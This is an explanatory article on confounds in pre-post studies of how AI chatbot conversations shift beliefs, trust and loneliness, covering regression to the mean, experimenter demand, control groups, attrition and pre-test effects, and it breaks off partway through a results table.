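# Confounds in before-and-after studies of how AI conversations change attitudes, trust and wellbeing

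## What a before-and-after comparison measures, and what else can move the answer

A before-and-after study asks people a question, exposes them to something, and asks the same question again. Researchers in education, medicine and psychology have long used this method to measure the effects of a lesson, a drug or a film. Since chatbots built on large language models came into wide use, it has also become a common way to test whether a conversation with AI shifts a political opinion, weakens a belief in a conspiracy theory, raises trust in the system or eases loneliness. The difference between the two answers is the pre-post measure. A confound is anything other than the conversation that could have produced that difference.

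In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) used a typical version of the procedure. US adults from an online panel described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. A language model condensed each description into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) through 50 (uncertain) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people who gave a rating of 50 or more. Each participant then chatted with an AI that argued against the belief, and rated the same statement again. In the second of two experiments, average belief among people who had this chat fell 14.6 points, from 80.5 to 65.9.

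It is tempting to read the 14.6 as the effect of the chat. Strictly it is a total:

> observed change = effect of the conversation + pre-test reactivity + demand + novelty + regression to the mean + outside events + measurement error

Researchers want to measure the effect of the conversation, which is the change in belief or feeling that the exchange itself caused. Pre-test reactivity is the effect of answering the first questionnaire on later answers or on the response to the treatment. For instance, the first weigh-in of a weight-loss study may prompt some people to diet. A demand effect is a change in answers that occurs because participants guess what the researcher expects and respond to that guess. Someone who rates a belief on a slider, reads an AI's case against it, and then sees the same slider again can guess which way their rating is supposed to move. Orne (1962) named the cues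 that make such guesses possible "demand characteristics" in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*.

A novelty effect is a response to a system's newness that fades as people get used to it. Regression to the mean is the tendency of people chosen for extreme scores to score nearer the average when measured again. Outside events are whatever else happens between the two measurements, including changes that come with time, such as people tiring, recovering or finishing their exams. Measurement error is the imprecision in any single answer, from causes such as a careless click, a rounded number or a bad morning. These errors mostly cancel out in a large group, but if the researchers picked people by their scores, the errors show up as regression to the mean. Treating the measured change as a sum of separate parts is a simplification, because the parts can affect one another.

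Most of this list goes back to Campbell and Stanley's *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research* (1963), which sets out twelve threats to a valid inference. It introduces the study that measures a single group before and after as a "bad example". To illustrate the effect of outside events, it describes a 1940 classroom study in which students answered attitude questions before and after reading Nazi propaganda. The students' attitudes changed, but France fell while they were doing the reading, and Campbell and Stanley thought the news was a more likely cause than the propaganda.

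### Regression to the mean

Regression needs working through, because it produces a change of predictable size and direction when nothing at all has happened. Take a loneliness scale on which the population averages 50, and suppose that scores on two occasions correlate at 0.7 (a correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their exact place in the ranking, and 0 that the first score said nothing about the second). A study of a companion chatbot recruits only lonely people, and their first scores average 76, which is 26 points above the population. If the population's average and spread stay the same, the expected score at the second measurement is

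> 50 + 0.7 × 26 = 68.2

That is a fall of 7.8 points without any treatment. A single score reflects both a person's lasting level of loneliness and how their week went. Recruiting people with high scores brings in some who are always lonely and some who are having an unusually bad week, and many of those bad weeks are over by the next measurement. The value of 0.7 is realistic, since *UCLA Loneliness Scale (Version 3)* (1996), an evaluation of the best-known loneliness questionnaire, gives a correlation of 0.73 between scores a year apart.

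The same arithmetic can create a false pattern within the group. A participant who starts at 90 should fall by 12 points and one who starts at 60 by only 3. If a researcher sorts people by their first score, the chatbot will appear to have helped the loneliest people most, even if it helped nobody.

In *The need to control for regression to the mean*, Yu and Chen (2015) deliberately produced a false conformity effect. They asked 13 students to rate the attractiveness of 280 faces. After each rating, the students heard that other people's average rating was on the screen but hidden from them. A computer assigned each face a made-up group rating above, below or equal to the student's own. Half an hour later the students rated the faces again, and the standard analysis from earlier experiments showed them moving towards group ratings they had never seen. This happened because faces with high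 first ratings had more often been assigned a lower group rating, and high ratings tended to fall the second time without any influence. When Yu and Chen controlled for the first rating, the apparent conformity disappeared.

The amount of regression to expect depends heavily on the time between the two questions. Over a few minutes, people remember their answer and are in much the same mood, so the correlation between the two answers is close to 1, but it drops over weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) includes both intervals. Control participants whose initial ratings were above 5 showed no reliable change after five minutes, but their ratings had fallen at a follow-up about two weeks later. Regression is therefore a minor concern in most single-sitting persuasion studies but a serious one in month-long studies of wellbeing.

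*Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a before-and-after study with no comparison group, in which 176 South Korean students chatted for four weeks with Luda Lee, a chatbot with the persona of a 22-year-old student. Their average loneliness score fell by 1.6 points, from 27.97 to 26.39. They had started 6.5 points above the average of 21.46 that an earlier survey found for Korean students. If the students had been selected for high loneliness scores, and the retest correlation was 0.73, regression to the mean alone would predict a fall of about 1.8 points (0.27 × 6.5), more than the observed fall.

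That figure is an upper estimate. Kim and colleagues did not select students by their loneliness scores, and a group that is extreme for other reasons tends to regress less. Scores are probably also more correlated over four weeks than over a year, which would reduce regression further. Still, students may well sign up to talk with a companion chatbot during a lonely stretch, and without a comparison group it is impossible to tell how much of the 1.6-point change came from that.

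### What a randomised control group removes

The remedy is a second group that answers the same questions at the same times without having the conversation under study. Suppose the lonely recruits in the worked example are randomly split into two groups. Loneliness falls by 12 points in the group with the chatbot and by 8 in the group without it. The chatbot's estimated effect is the 4-point difference, and the other two thirds of the chatbot group's improvement would have happened anyway.

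Researchers often divide such a result by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary, so that they can compare studies that use different scales. If the loneliness scale has an SD of 20 points, the 4 points are 0.2 SD, and the uncorrected 12 points would have been 0.6 SD.

The subtraction works because random assignment, with enough people, gives the groups nearly the same mix of temperaments, opinions and bad weeks. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), three random groups of about 500 people averaged 51.3, 49.6 and 49.3 on a 100-point attitude scale before any treatment, differences well within what chance produces. Because the groups start out alike, they regress toward the mean by about the same amount. They also live through the same news and exam season, and both answer the questionnaire twice. The effects of regression to the mean, outside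 events and being asked again therefore cancel out when one group's change is subtracted from the other's.

In AI studies, the comparison group usually has a control conversation, a chat with an AI on an unrelated topic. In Costello and colleagues' study, this group talked about the American medical system, firefighters, or cats and dogs. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 1.4 points in that group and by 14.6 points in the group whose AI argued against the theory. Everyone started with a belief rating of at least 50, which makes regression to the mean likely, but there was hardly any over the length of one chat.

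A control group can also reveal an effect that the raw change hides. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, people placed their opinion on a scale from "not far enough" to "too far". The control group drifted 0.22 points towards "not far enough". The group in the "too far" condition moved 0.18 points in the other direction, so the estimated effect is 0.40 points, more than twice the raw change. The control group's drift differs reliably from zero, but the treated group's change does not (the standard errors work out at about 0.07 and 0.10). An analyst who tested each group separately and never compared the two could wrongly conclude that the treatment had no effect. Campbell and Stanley criticised this practice in 1963.

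*Revisiting the debriefing debate*, a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies), gives an extreme example of how much a missing control group can matter. It covers psychological debriefing, a structured talk soon after a traumatic event at work that is meant to prevent post-traumatic stress. In the studies without a control group, symptoms fell by 1.78 SD on average, a very large improvement. In the randomised trials, the difference was 0.05 SD, with a margin of error that included zero. The two sets of studies differ in more than design, but many people recover from a shock with time, and a before-and-after comparison includes that recovery in the measured effect.

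### What survives randomisation

Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, but they can still come to expect different things afterwards. Klein, Doyen and colleagues (2012), in *Low Hopes, High Expectations*, explain that an influence that is the same in every group only adds noise, while one that differs between groups can create a false effect. Demand, the tendency of participants to give the answers they think the researcher wants, often differs between groups. A person who has chatted about cats and dogs has no particular reason to think that the researcher wants a lower conspiracy rating, but a person whose AI spent the whole chat arguing against the conspiracy has an obvious one. The control conversation in *Just the Facts* therefore rules out regression to the mean but not demand. To test for demand, researchers need a different kind of experiment, in which they deliberately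 vary what participants believe about the study's aim.

The gap in expectations can be even wider in trials of companion chatbots. Hedrih (2025), in *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds*, describes a trial by Xinyuan Lu and Wan Guo with 120 severely lonely Chinese students. Half followed a detailed plan of conversations with Replika, a commercial companion app. The other half had access to counselling services and mental health events at their college. Loneliness was lower in the Replika group after one, three and five months. Regression to the mean cannot explain the difference, even though all the students were selected for high loneliness scores, because they were randomly assigned to the two groups. But the students probably knew which group was the experimental one, as Hedrih points out, and they rated their own loneliness. *The Pervasive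 Problem With Placebos in Psychology* explains that a control activity isolates the effect of the treatment only if both groups expect the same improvement, which is unlikely when one group uses a new app and the other is offered college services and events.

The first questionnaire can also affect the difference between the treated and control groups. If answering it shifts everyone's second answers equally, the shift cancels when the groups are compared, but a change in how the treatment works does not cancel. Campbell and Stanley imagined an audience that fills in a hundred-item test on anti-Semitism and then watches *Gentleman's Agreement*, a film against prejudice that some people might otherwise enjoy purely as a love story. The test would make the film's theme obvious. Both groups in such an experiment take the test, so the difference between them is a true effect of the film, but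 perhaps only on people who have just taken a test about prejudice. In the few results that Campbell and Stanley could find, the first test either did not change the treatment's effect or weakened it. Later experiments have directly compared people who did and did not answer a first questionnaire.

Differential attrition, which is dropout that differs between groups in amount or kind, can undo the balance created by random assignment. Suppose the chatbot in the loneliness example has no effect, so that both groups would fall by an average of 8 points. A fifth of the chatbot group, who are not improving at all, get bored with the app and leave. The rest average a fall of 10 points, so the chatbot appears to reduce loneliness by 2 points. Equal dropout rates would not rule out this bias if different sorts of people left each group.

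Dropout was a mild problem in the study by Costello and colleagues. Of the people whose AI argued with them, 5.1% left before the second rating, against 2.4% with the control conversation and 0.8% in a third group that read a single message from the AI. People who quit in the middle of an argument may be the ones it annoyed. When the researchers assigned every dropout a change of zero, the estimated effect fell from about 13.1 points to 12.5. Some dropouts may have left more convinced than they came, which would reduce the effect further. But even if all 18 dropouts in the argued-with group had started near its average and gone to 100, that group would still have fallen by about 12.9 points. Dropout of 5% is too low to erase a large effect, but losing a third of the participants could erase a small one.

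The measured effect of a treatment also depends on the choice of control, because the control condition has effects of its own. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, measured this across 333 randomised trials. Patients on waiting lists improved by 0.37 SD without therapy, and patients receiving their usual care improved by 0.64 SD. Therapy therefore looked about 50% more effective in trials with waiting lists (0.95 SD) than in trials with usual care (0.63 SD), although there was little sign that therapy patients improved more in the waiting-list trials.

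In AI studies, the equivalent decision is what the control group talks about, and with whom. A dull task makes the chatbot look good by comparison. A novel one may hide part of the effect, or it may be what the question requires. *DeliberationBench* (2026), which tests how chatbots influence views on policy, had its control participants chat with the same AI systems about travel. Six of its twelve topics concerned relations between people and chatbots, and simply using a chatbot might change someone's views on those. Because both groups used one, comparing them removes that influence and leaves the effect of discussing the topic. To measure how chatbot use as a whole changes opinions about AI, a researcher would need a control group that didn't use a chatbot.

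### Whether the effect is real, and whether it occurs outside the study

Campbell and Stanley distinguished internal validity, which is whether the conversation caused the measured difference among these participants, from external validity, which is whether the same thing happens to other people, in other settings and at other times. Regression to the mean, demand that differs between groups and differential attrition threaten internal validity. A questionnaire that primes people for the treatment threatens external validity, and so does novelty. People may feel less lonely in their first weeks with a chatbot because it is new to them, and although that relief is real, it is weak evidence of how they will feel in the second year. In Kim and colleagues' study, 84% of the students had never used a social chatbot or had tried one only once or twice.

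Randomisation answers much of the first question but little of the second. Campbell and Stanley held that no experiment can settle external validity by logic, because every generalisation goes beyond the cases studied. Researchers can, however, measure outcomes closer to the ones they care about. They can measure retention, the share of the immediate effect still measurable at a later follow-up, to see whether a change lasts beyond the minutes after a chat. They can also measure behavioural outcomes, such as whether people sign, donate or follow advice, instead of relying only on slider ratings.

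Preregistration helps readers judge how much to believe a reported result. It is a public, dated record of hypotheses, outcomes and analyses, made before researchers see the data, and it limits their freedom to pick whichever comparison came out well. Costello and colleagues, for example, preregistered the entry threshold of 50 but state that they decided on the check for dropouts afterwards.

The proper support for a claim that something makes no meaningful difference is an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect is smaller than a stated bound. Failing to find a difference is much weaker evidence. In their first experiment, Costello and colleagues checked whether it mattered that people had written out their evidence before giving the first rating. One group gave the rating before writing, and their belief fell by 10.3 points in the chat, compared with 10.9 under the usual order.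 The plausible range for the difference ran from about 5 points in one direction to 3 in the other, so the experiment rules out an influence of 6 points but not one of 3, which would be more than a quarter of the effect.

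## Experiments that deliberately tell participants what the researcher expects

Orne, who coined the term "demand characteristics", illustrated the idea with push-ups. He asked some acquaintances for a favour and, when they agreed, told them to do five push-ups. They asked why. Others, who had agreed to take part in a short experiment, typically responded to the same instruction by asking where. While preparing a study of hypnosis, he also looked for a task so pointless that people would refuse to do it. In one attempt, he gave each participant about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do per sheet. The participants were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours.

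Orne argued that people who volunteer for an experiment want it to succeed. They pick up its purpose from the recruitment notice, the instructions and the procedure, and try to be a "good subject", someone whose behaviour supports the hypothesis. In *This Week's Citation Classic*, Orne (1979) described the participant as active rather than merely responding passively to stimuli.

The push-up and addition experiments show how readily people follow an explicit instruction. In a persuasion trial, though, nobody tells participants to lower their ratings, so any demand effect depends on their guesses about what the researcher expects. Asking them afterwards what they thought the study was about is a weak check, because the question may prompt the guess. Several research groups have therefore told a random part of their sample what the researchers expect and measured how much the answers change.

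### Bounding an effect with opposing cues

The most developed version of this approach comes from de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2019), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*. They start by splitting the measured difference between a treated group and a control group into three parts:

> measured effect = true effect + demand in the treated group − demand in the control group

Demand distorts the measured effect only when it differs between conditions. In their example, a person decides how much of $10 to give to a stranger, and would otherwise give $4 whether or not the stranger knew about the choice. If told that the stranger knows, the person guesses that the researcher hopes for generosity and gives $5. If told that the stranger doesn't know, the person guesses that the researcher wants to see selfishness and gives nothing. The experiment therefore measures an effect of $5 when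 the true effect is zero.

Researchers can push participants' guesses about what is expected of them in a known direction, even though they cannot observe those guesses. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth did this with two kinds of cue. A weak cue stated an expectation, for example that people who saw these instructions would invest more than they normally would. A strong cue made a request: "You will do us a favor if you", followed by the desired behaviour. Both had a positive version, which encouraged more of the behaviour, and a negative version, which encouraged less.

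If the cues are at least as powerful as any hints already in the study, the answer people would have given without demand lies between the average under the negative cue and the average under the positive cue. The same reasoning gives limits for a treatment effect:

> upper bound = treated group with positive cue − control group with negative cue
>
> lower bound = treated group with negative cue − control group with positive cue

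The upper bound is the result if demand exaggerated the effect as much as possible, and the lower bound is the result if demand hid as much of the effect as possible.

One of the experiments tested whether pay makes people work harder. Participants alternately pressed two keys for ten minutes and scored a point for each pair of presses. Some earned nothing, and others earned one cent per 100 points. With the strong cues, the average scores were as follows.

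| | Asked to work less hard | No cue | Asked to work harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 1,020 | 1,364 | 1,620 |
| One cent per 100 points | 1,796 | 1,904 | 1,968 |

Without cues, the bonus raised scores by 540 points, or 0.69 SD. The upper bound is 1,968 − 1,020 = 948 points (1.21 SD) and the lower bound is 1,796 − 1,620 = 176 points (0.23 SD). Even under the least favorable assumption about demand, people would still have worked harder for pay. The weak cues gave much tighter bounds, from 0.67 to 0.75 SD. That range is narrower than the sampling error, since each bound has a standard error of about 0.08 SD.

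Across eleven tasks and about 19,000 online participants, answers under the positive and negative weak cues differed by 0.13 SD on average. Under the strong cues, they differed by about 0.6 SD on average, ranging from 0.23 to 1.06 across tasks. These figures compare two opposing cues, so the effect in either direction is smaller, roughly half the difference if the two cues work equally well.

The results look more worrying if the strong cues seem closer to an ordinary study than the weak cues do. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth reported both kinds of cue in both versions of their paper. In the earlier version (2017), they put the strong cues first and wrote of "significant potential for bias due to demand effects". In the published version, they put the weak cues first and called typical demand effects "probably modest".

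One of the method's two assumptions is that people, on average, follow a cue rather than defy it. To check this, the researchers had 999 people do a task without a cue and then repeat it with a strong one. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% did not change, and 5% moved the opposite way.

The other assumption, that the cue outweighs any hints already in the study, is harder to check because nobody can observe how participants would answer without any hints. As a rough test, de Quidt and colleagues compared their cues with five earlier studies of the giving game that had varied participants' anonymity or the presence of a foreign observer, both of which might create demand. Those changes altered giving by about 21% on average, compared with 17% for the weak cues and 42% for the strong cues. A weak cue is therefore about as powerful as some features of real experiments, but not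 clearly more powerful.

### Revealing the hypothesis in opinion surveys

Giving an opinion is very different from dividing a dollar. *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (Mummolo and Peterson, 2018) examined the same question for political attitudes by repeating five well-known experimental designs with more than 12,000 people. In one, participants read about a white supremacist group's request to hold a rally, and half of them saw an article that stressed free speech. In another, participants considered whether the United States should use force against a country developing nuclear weapons, which was described as a democracy to only some of them. The others concerned partisan news, welfare recipients and racial bias in hiring.

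Before each experiment, Mummolo and Peterson told some participants nothing about its purpose. They gave others a hint, a plain statement of the hypothesis, or a statement predicting either a positive or a negative effect. They then compared the treatment effect among informed and uninformed people. Good subjects would have shown a larger effect when they knew the hypothesis, but these participants did not. In the only borderline result, informed people were less likely to confirm a hypothesis about partisan news, and this did not recur when the researchers repeated that experiment.

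The researchers then tried to create a demand effect by offering some participants a 25-cent bonus if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace whose workers often take part in research, the bonus increased the effect of describing the country as a democracy by 14 percentage points. It also increased the effect in the welfare experiment by 5 points, though that result was borderline statistically significant. In samples from the survey company Qualtrics, the bonus made no detectable difference. So at least some Mechanical Turk workers could produce the expected result when they had a reason to, but being told the hypothesis was not enough of a reason.

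Some people in the uninformed group may have guessed the hypothesis and acted on it. To check this, Mummolo and Peterson looked at participants who took part in more than one experiment. Uninformed people who had correctly guessed the purpose of their first experiment showed an effect 6 points larger in the next one than those who had not, but the standard error was 4 points, so the difference could easily be chance. If it were real and due entirely to demand effects, it would inflate an average effect from about 18 points to 21. They then reduced 40 published survey effects by 3 points each. Two lost statistical significance, and four that were already not significant changed sign. A 3-point bias matters little for an 18-point effect, but it would account for most of a 4-point one.

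*No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2025) tested conditions closer to those of a persuasion trial. The researchers recruited 2,254 people through Prolific, another online research platform, for three preregistered experiments: a money-giving game, a moral dilemma and an intervention meant to change attitudes towards a group. Telling participants the hypothesis changed what they believed the study was about, but the researchers found no evidence that it changed their behaviour, judgments or attitudes.

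The attitude intervention is the most relevant of the three because, like a persuasion chat, it is meant to change people's minds. But if the sample was split evenly across three experiments with two groups each, a simple comparison of two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.14 SD and could miss an effect as large as the average gap between weak cues.

### Trying to manufacture a false result

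Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, imagined an "ill-intentioned" researcher who uses strong cues to distort a comparison as much as possible, asking one group to choose higher numbers and the other lower ones. The participants were 236 students from a university laboratory's pool, 756 Mechanical Turk workers and 732 people from Prolific.

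Three of the four comparisons tested effects that earlier research had established. In one, participants divided $20 between themselves and a food bank, and the researchers sometimes matched each donated dollar with another. Among the students, matching raised the amount the food bank received from $8.92 to $17.54. Winichakul and colleagues then compared people asked to give less with matching to people asked to give more without it, so that the cues opposed the effect. The difference shrank from $8.62 to $6.20 but remained clear. None of the three established effects disappeared or reversed in any of the samples.

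In the fourth comparison, participants decided how much money to postpone for a week, starting either today or tomorrow. Earlier work had found that the starting day made no difference. Opposing cues created a significant difference in both online samples but not among the students. Online participants responded somewhat more to the cues, and there were about three times as many of them, so the statistical test could detect smaller shifts. A larger sample reduces random error but not demand. In a trial with thousands of participants, a bias of a few hundredths of an SD can be statistically significant and look like a small, precisely measured effect.

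Participants' answers shifted only modestly given how blunt the requests were. Compared with no cue, the positive cue moved answers by 0.15 SD on Mechanical Turk and 0.10 SD on Prolific, and the negative cue moved them by 0.08 and 0.10 SD. The gap between opposing cues was 0.23 SD on Mechanical Turk and 0.20 SD on Prolific, compared with about 0.6 SD in the earlier experiments that used the same style of request. Winichakul and colleagues suggest that the participant pool may have changed since 2016 and 2017, or that differences in tasks and quality checks may explain the smaller effect.

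### A small average with a wide spread

In *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics*, Coles, Wyatt and Frank pooled 252 effects from 52 studies that deliberately varied what participants were told about the hypothesis. On average, participants' responses shifted towards the hypothesis by g = 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.31), where g is the difference between groups in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size.

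The average effect is less informative than the spread of effects across studies. The effect in a new study would probably fall between −0.46 and 0.89 (the prediction interval). At the low end, telling people the hypothesis makes them resist it moderately, which can hide a real effect. At the high end, it produces a large shift in the hypothesis's favour, which can create a false effect. If the effects follow a bell curve with the spread that the meta-analysis reports, about a quarter of them are below zero and about a third are above 0.36.

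De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review this research in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that the potential impact of demand is limited. They consider good design normally sufficient, and recommend bounding the effect where doubts remain. Because their conclusion depends on good design, it applies more to economics experiments than to typical AI persuasion studies. Experimental economists usually hide the hypothesis, show each person only one version of the task, and pay people according to their anonymous choices. A typical AI persuasion study asks each person the same question twice, with an obvious attempt at persuasion in between, and pays them the same whatever they answer.

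### How the null results and the 0.21 can both be right

One reason for the weak responses is that many people don't take in the cue. In Mummolo and Peterson's surveys, 33% of uninformed participants picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. Telling participants the hypothesis raised that share by only 14 to 19 points in the first survey, and by less in the Qualtrics samples. If learning the hypothesis made a person's response to the treatment 10 points larger, and an additional 19% of participants learned it, the average effect would grow by 1.9 points, too little to detect in most surveys. In a nationally representative panel studied by De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, about 65% of people failed an attention check, and those who passed responded more to the cues. Inattention can't fully explain the weak responses, though, because Woodley and colleagues changed people's beliefs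 about the hypothesis and still saw no change in their answers.

Compliance and resistance may also cancel out. If 40% of a sample moved half an SD towards the hypothesis and 30% moved half an SD away from it, the average shift would be only 0.05 SD, even though 70% of people had changed their answers. The evidence is mixed. The negative effects in the meta-analysis suggest that resistance sometimes outweighs compliance. In the economic games, however, only 5% of people defied a strong cue, and the cues left the spread of answers about the same or slightly narrower. Shifts in opposite directions would have widened it. People may resist cues about their political opinions more than cues about sharing a dollar, because they have more at stake in their opinions.

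The wording of the cue also matters. A plain statement tells participants what the researcher expects, a request for a favour also gives them a social reason to comply, and a bonus adds a financial one. The strong cues in the economic games had more than four times the effect of the weak ones, and the 14-point shift in the survey about war appeared only with payment. Effects will vary widely in a meta-analysis that combines studies in which participants had different motives.

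The kind of outcome may also affect how much participants respond to cues about what the researcher expects. De Quidt and colleagues found similar responses whether choices involved real money or were hypothetical, but the stakes were only about a dollar, which may be too little to matter. In the key-pressing task, though, people without a bonus responded about three and a half times as much to the strong cues as people with one.

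Participants might also change what they feel to match what the researcher seems to expect, an ability called phenomenological control. *How participants create illusory experiences to help experimenters* examines this possibility in four studies with 2,042 people. Earlier work had found that people with more of this ability report larger changes in some experiments that do not control for demand. A person who feels calmer after talking with a companion chatbot might therefore report the feeling honestly, but have produced it because the study seemed to call for it. Promising anonymity or asking for honest answers would not remove that kind of demand.

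### From vignettes to conversations with AI

Most of the reassuring experiments used tasks whose purpose was fairly hard to work out. In Mummolo and Peterson's war scenario, each participant saw one description of one country. To help the researchers, participants had to realise that other people were reading a different description and work out which answer would widen the gap between the groups. Participants in the conspiracy trial by Costello and colleagues don't need to reason this way, because the repeated slider makes it plain which way the researchers hope their answers will move.

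It is uncertain whether these results apply to AI conversations, where participants are less likely to miss the study's purpose because several rounds of argument are harder to skim past than a sentence in the instructions. If nearly everyone already knows the hypothesis, announcing it will change little. If a trial announced the hypothesis and found no difference, participants may not act on their guesses, or both groups may have made the same guess and acted on it equally. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to contradict the obvious guess, for example by saying they expect the conversation to strengthen the belief.

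The contradicting cue also has to be convincing, and the model behind the bounding method shows how convincing. Put a participant's belief about the researcher's wishes on a scale from −1 (certain that the researcher wants a lower rating) to +1 (certain that the researcher wants a higher one). Let *s* be the belief suggested by the study itself and *c* the belief that the cue alone would suggest. The combined belief is

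> (s + c) / (1 + s × c)

Suppose a cue in favour of higher ratings has a strength of 0.5. If a vignette hints only faintly at a lower rating, with *s* = −0.3, the combined belief is 0.2 / 0.85, or about +0.24. The cue has reversed the participant's guess about what the researcher wants, so the answers given under the two opposing cues bound the demand-free answer. If a long argument makes the aim obvious, with *s* = −0.9, the combined belief is −0.4 / 0.55, or about −0.73. The participant still thinks the researcher wants a lower rating, so the bounds may not contain the true answer. A weak cue that works well in an economic game might therefore fail after a persuasive chat.

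Participants who know what result the researcher expects may still resist it. A participant may suspect that the study is testing whether AI can manipulate people, and hold their rating steady to show that it can't. Someone who has just put a belief in writing may also hold their rating steady to avoid looking inconsistent. Either reaction would make the AI appear less persuasive than it is, which matters when a developer cites a small effect as reassurance. *Demand characteristics in human–computer experiments* (2024) concludes that such experiments often don't control for demand, so it is hard to say from existing work how often either reaction occurs.

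A single conversation with an AI typically shifts attitudes by about 0.36 SD. Subtracting the meta-analysis average of 0.21 leaves 0.15, but this is not a sound estimate of persuasion, because the 0.21 is the effect of adding an explicit statement about the hypothesis, which ordinary trials don't include. The demand already present in a trial could be smaller or larger. Only the difference in demand between the persuasive chat and the control conversation biases the estimate, and the 0.21 does not measure that difference. Persuasion and demand may also not be additive, because people already convinced by the arguments have less reason to adjust their answers to please anyone. Even if subtraction were valid, the meta-analysis's prediction interval would put the remaining effect anywhere from −0.53 to 0.82.

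Bounds offer a better comparison, although for now they have to be calculated from responses to cues in other tasks. The table below assumes that cues have the same effect in the treated and control groups, and that positive and negative cues shift responses by equal amounts in opposite directions. Each bound then differs from the measured effect by the full gap between positive-cue and negative-cue responses, because it compares two groups given opposite cues.

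| Source of the cue response | Gap between opposing cues (SD) | Bounds on an effect of 0.36 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cues, de Quidt and colleagues | 0.13 | 0.23 to 0.49 |
| Strong cues on Prolific, Winichakul and colleagues | 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.56 |
| Strong cues, de Quidt and colleagues | 0.60 | −0.24 to 0.96 |

If participants respond to cues as in the top two rows, a typical AI persuasion effect would shrink but stay above zero. If they respond as strongly as in the bottom row, demand effects could account for all of it. The bottom row probably overstates demand effects in most chats, since few include a personal request to change one's answer, but the top row may understate them when a study's aim is this obvious. Experiments that disclose a chatbot's persuasive intent address a related question. Effects that last for weeks are some evidence that participants were not just trying to please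 the researcher in the moment.

Researchers running a persuasion trial could also measure how much these cues change their participants' answers by repeating one question. After recording the main result, they could ask the attitude question again, telling a random half of each group that they expected higher ratings and the other half that they expected lower ones. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth obtained similar results when they gave the cues to separate groups and when they repeated a task for the same people with a cue attached.

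## Experiments on whether asking the question beforehand changes the result

A pre-test is the question people answer before the treatment. Researchers have three main worries about it. It may prime the topic, so that someone who has just rated foreign aid already has it in mind when they encounter an argument about it. It may create pressure to stay consistent, because a person who chose 70 a few minutes ago may feel awkward choosing 40 now. It may also reveal the study's purpose, since repeating the question shows participants which answer the researchers are tracking.

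These influences change the measured effect in different directions. Consistency pressure shrinks it. Revealing the purpose enlarges it if participants want to help and shrinks it if they resist. Priming could enlarge it by making people pay closer attention to the argument, or shrink it if they have already thought of the argument's main points. An experiment could therefore find no overall influence because two of these influences cancelled out.

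A control group does not remove these influences if the pre-test changes how people respond to the treatment, as in Campbell and Stanley's example of the film against prejudice. *In randomization we trust?* (McCambridge, Kypri and Elbourne, 2014) raises the same concern about behaviour-change trials.

### The Solomon four-group design

To measure how a pre-test affects results, researchers need some participants who skip it. In the Solomon four-group design, they randomly assign people to treatment or control, and also randomly decide who in each group answers the question beforehand. McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011), in *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, reviewed health studies of this kind to see whether a first assessment made treated people more receptive or changed the control group's behaviour.

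The table below gives invented average scores at the end of such an experiment, on a 100-point scale of support for a policy. Suppose support averaged 50 in all four groups at the start.

| | Persuasive chat | Control chat | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the question beforehand | 59 | 52 | 7 |
| Did not answer it beforehand | 60 | 50 | 10 |

The pre-test alone raised support by 2 points in the control group, perhaps because it made people think about the policy. It also reduced the chat's estimated effect from 10 points to 7. A researcher who studied only the top left group would have seen support rise from 50 to 59 and attributed the 9-point rise to the chat.

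These experiments need many people. The pre-test's influence on the treatment effect is a difference between two differences, so its standard error is about twice that of the treatment effect in the whole sample. If the pre-test shrinks an effect by a fifth, researchers who compare only final scores need about a hundred times as many people to detect the shrinkage as to detect the effect itself. Small experiments will therefore usually find no significant influence, even when the pre-test does change the effect.

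### From "no bias" to a shrinkage of about a fifth

*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects* (Clifford, Sheagley and Piston, 2021) reports six survey experiments comparing designs with and without repeated measurement. The designs tended to give the same results, and repeated measurement made the estimates much more precise. The results may have matched partly because people don't keep close track of their answers. In an experiment on genetically modified food, about 41% of participants gave a different answer the second time, but 59% said their view had stayed the same. Clifford and colleagues encouraged researchers to use repeated measures whenever possible, and many did.

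In *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications* (2025), Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler then tested the advice with nearly ten times as many observations. They recruited 13,163 US adults through AmeriSpeak, a panel that invites randomly selected households, and through the opt-in platforms Prolific and Lucid. Every participant completed six short experiments. Four of these, chosen at random for each person, used a repeated measure, and the other two did not.

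Three of the experiments followed the Solomon pattern. Depending on the experiment, participants learned that foreign aid makes up about 1% of the federal budget, which party favours importing prescription drugs, or a good or bad point about genetically modified food. The other three compared two wordings of a question, such as asking about spending on "welfare" or on "assistance to the poor". Each person answered both wordings in the repeated version of these experiments and only one otherwise.

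The estimated effects in the Prolific sample, on a scale from 0 to 1, were as follows.

| Experiment | Single measure | Repeated measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid | 0.111 | 0.068 | −39% |
| Drug imports | 0.096 | 0.072 | −25% |
| Genetically modified food | 0.180 | 0.162 | −10% |
| Anti-poverty spending | 0.165 | 0.110 | −33% |
| Affirmative action | 0.094 | 0.053 | −43% |
| Opioid clinic | 0.071 | 0.126 | +77% |

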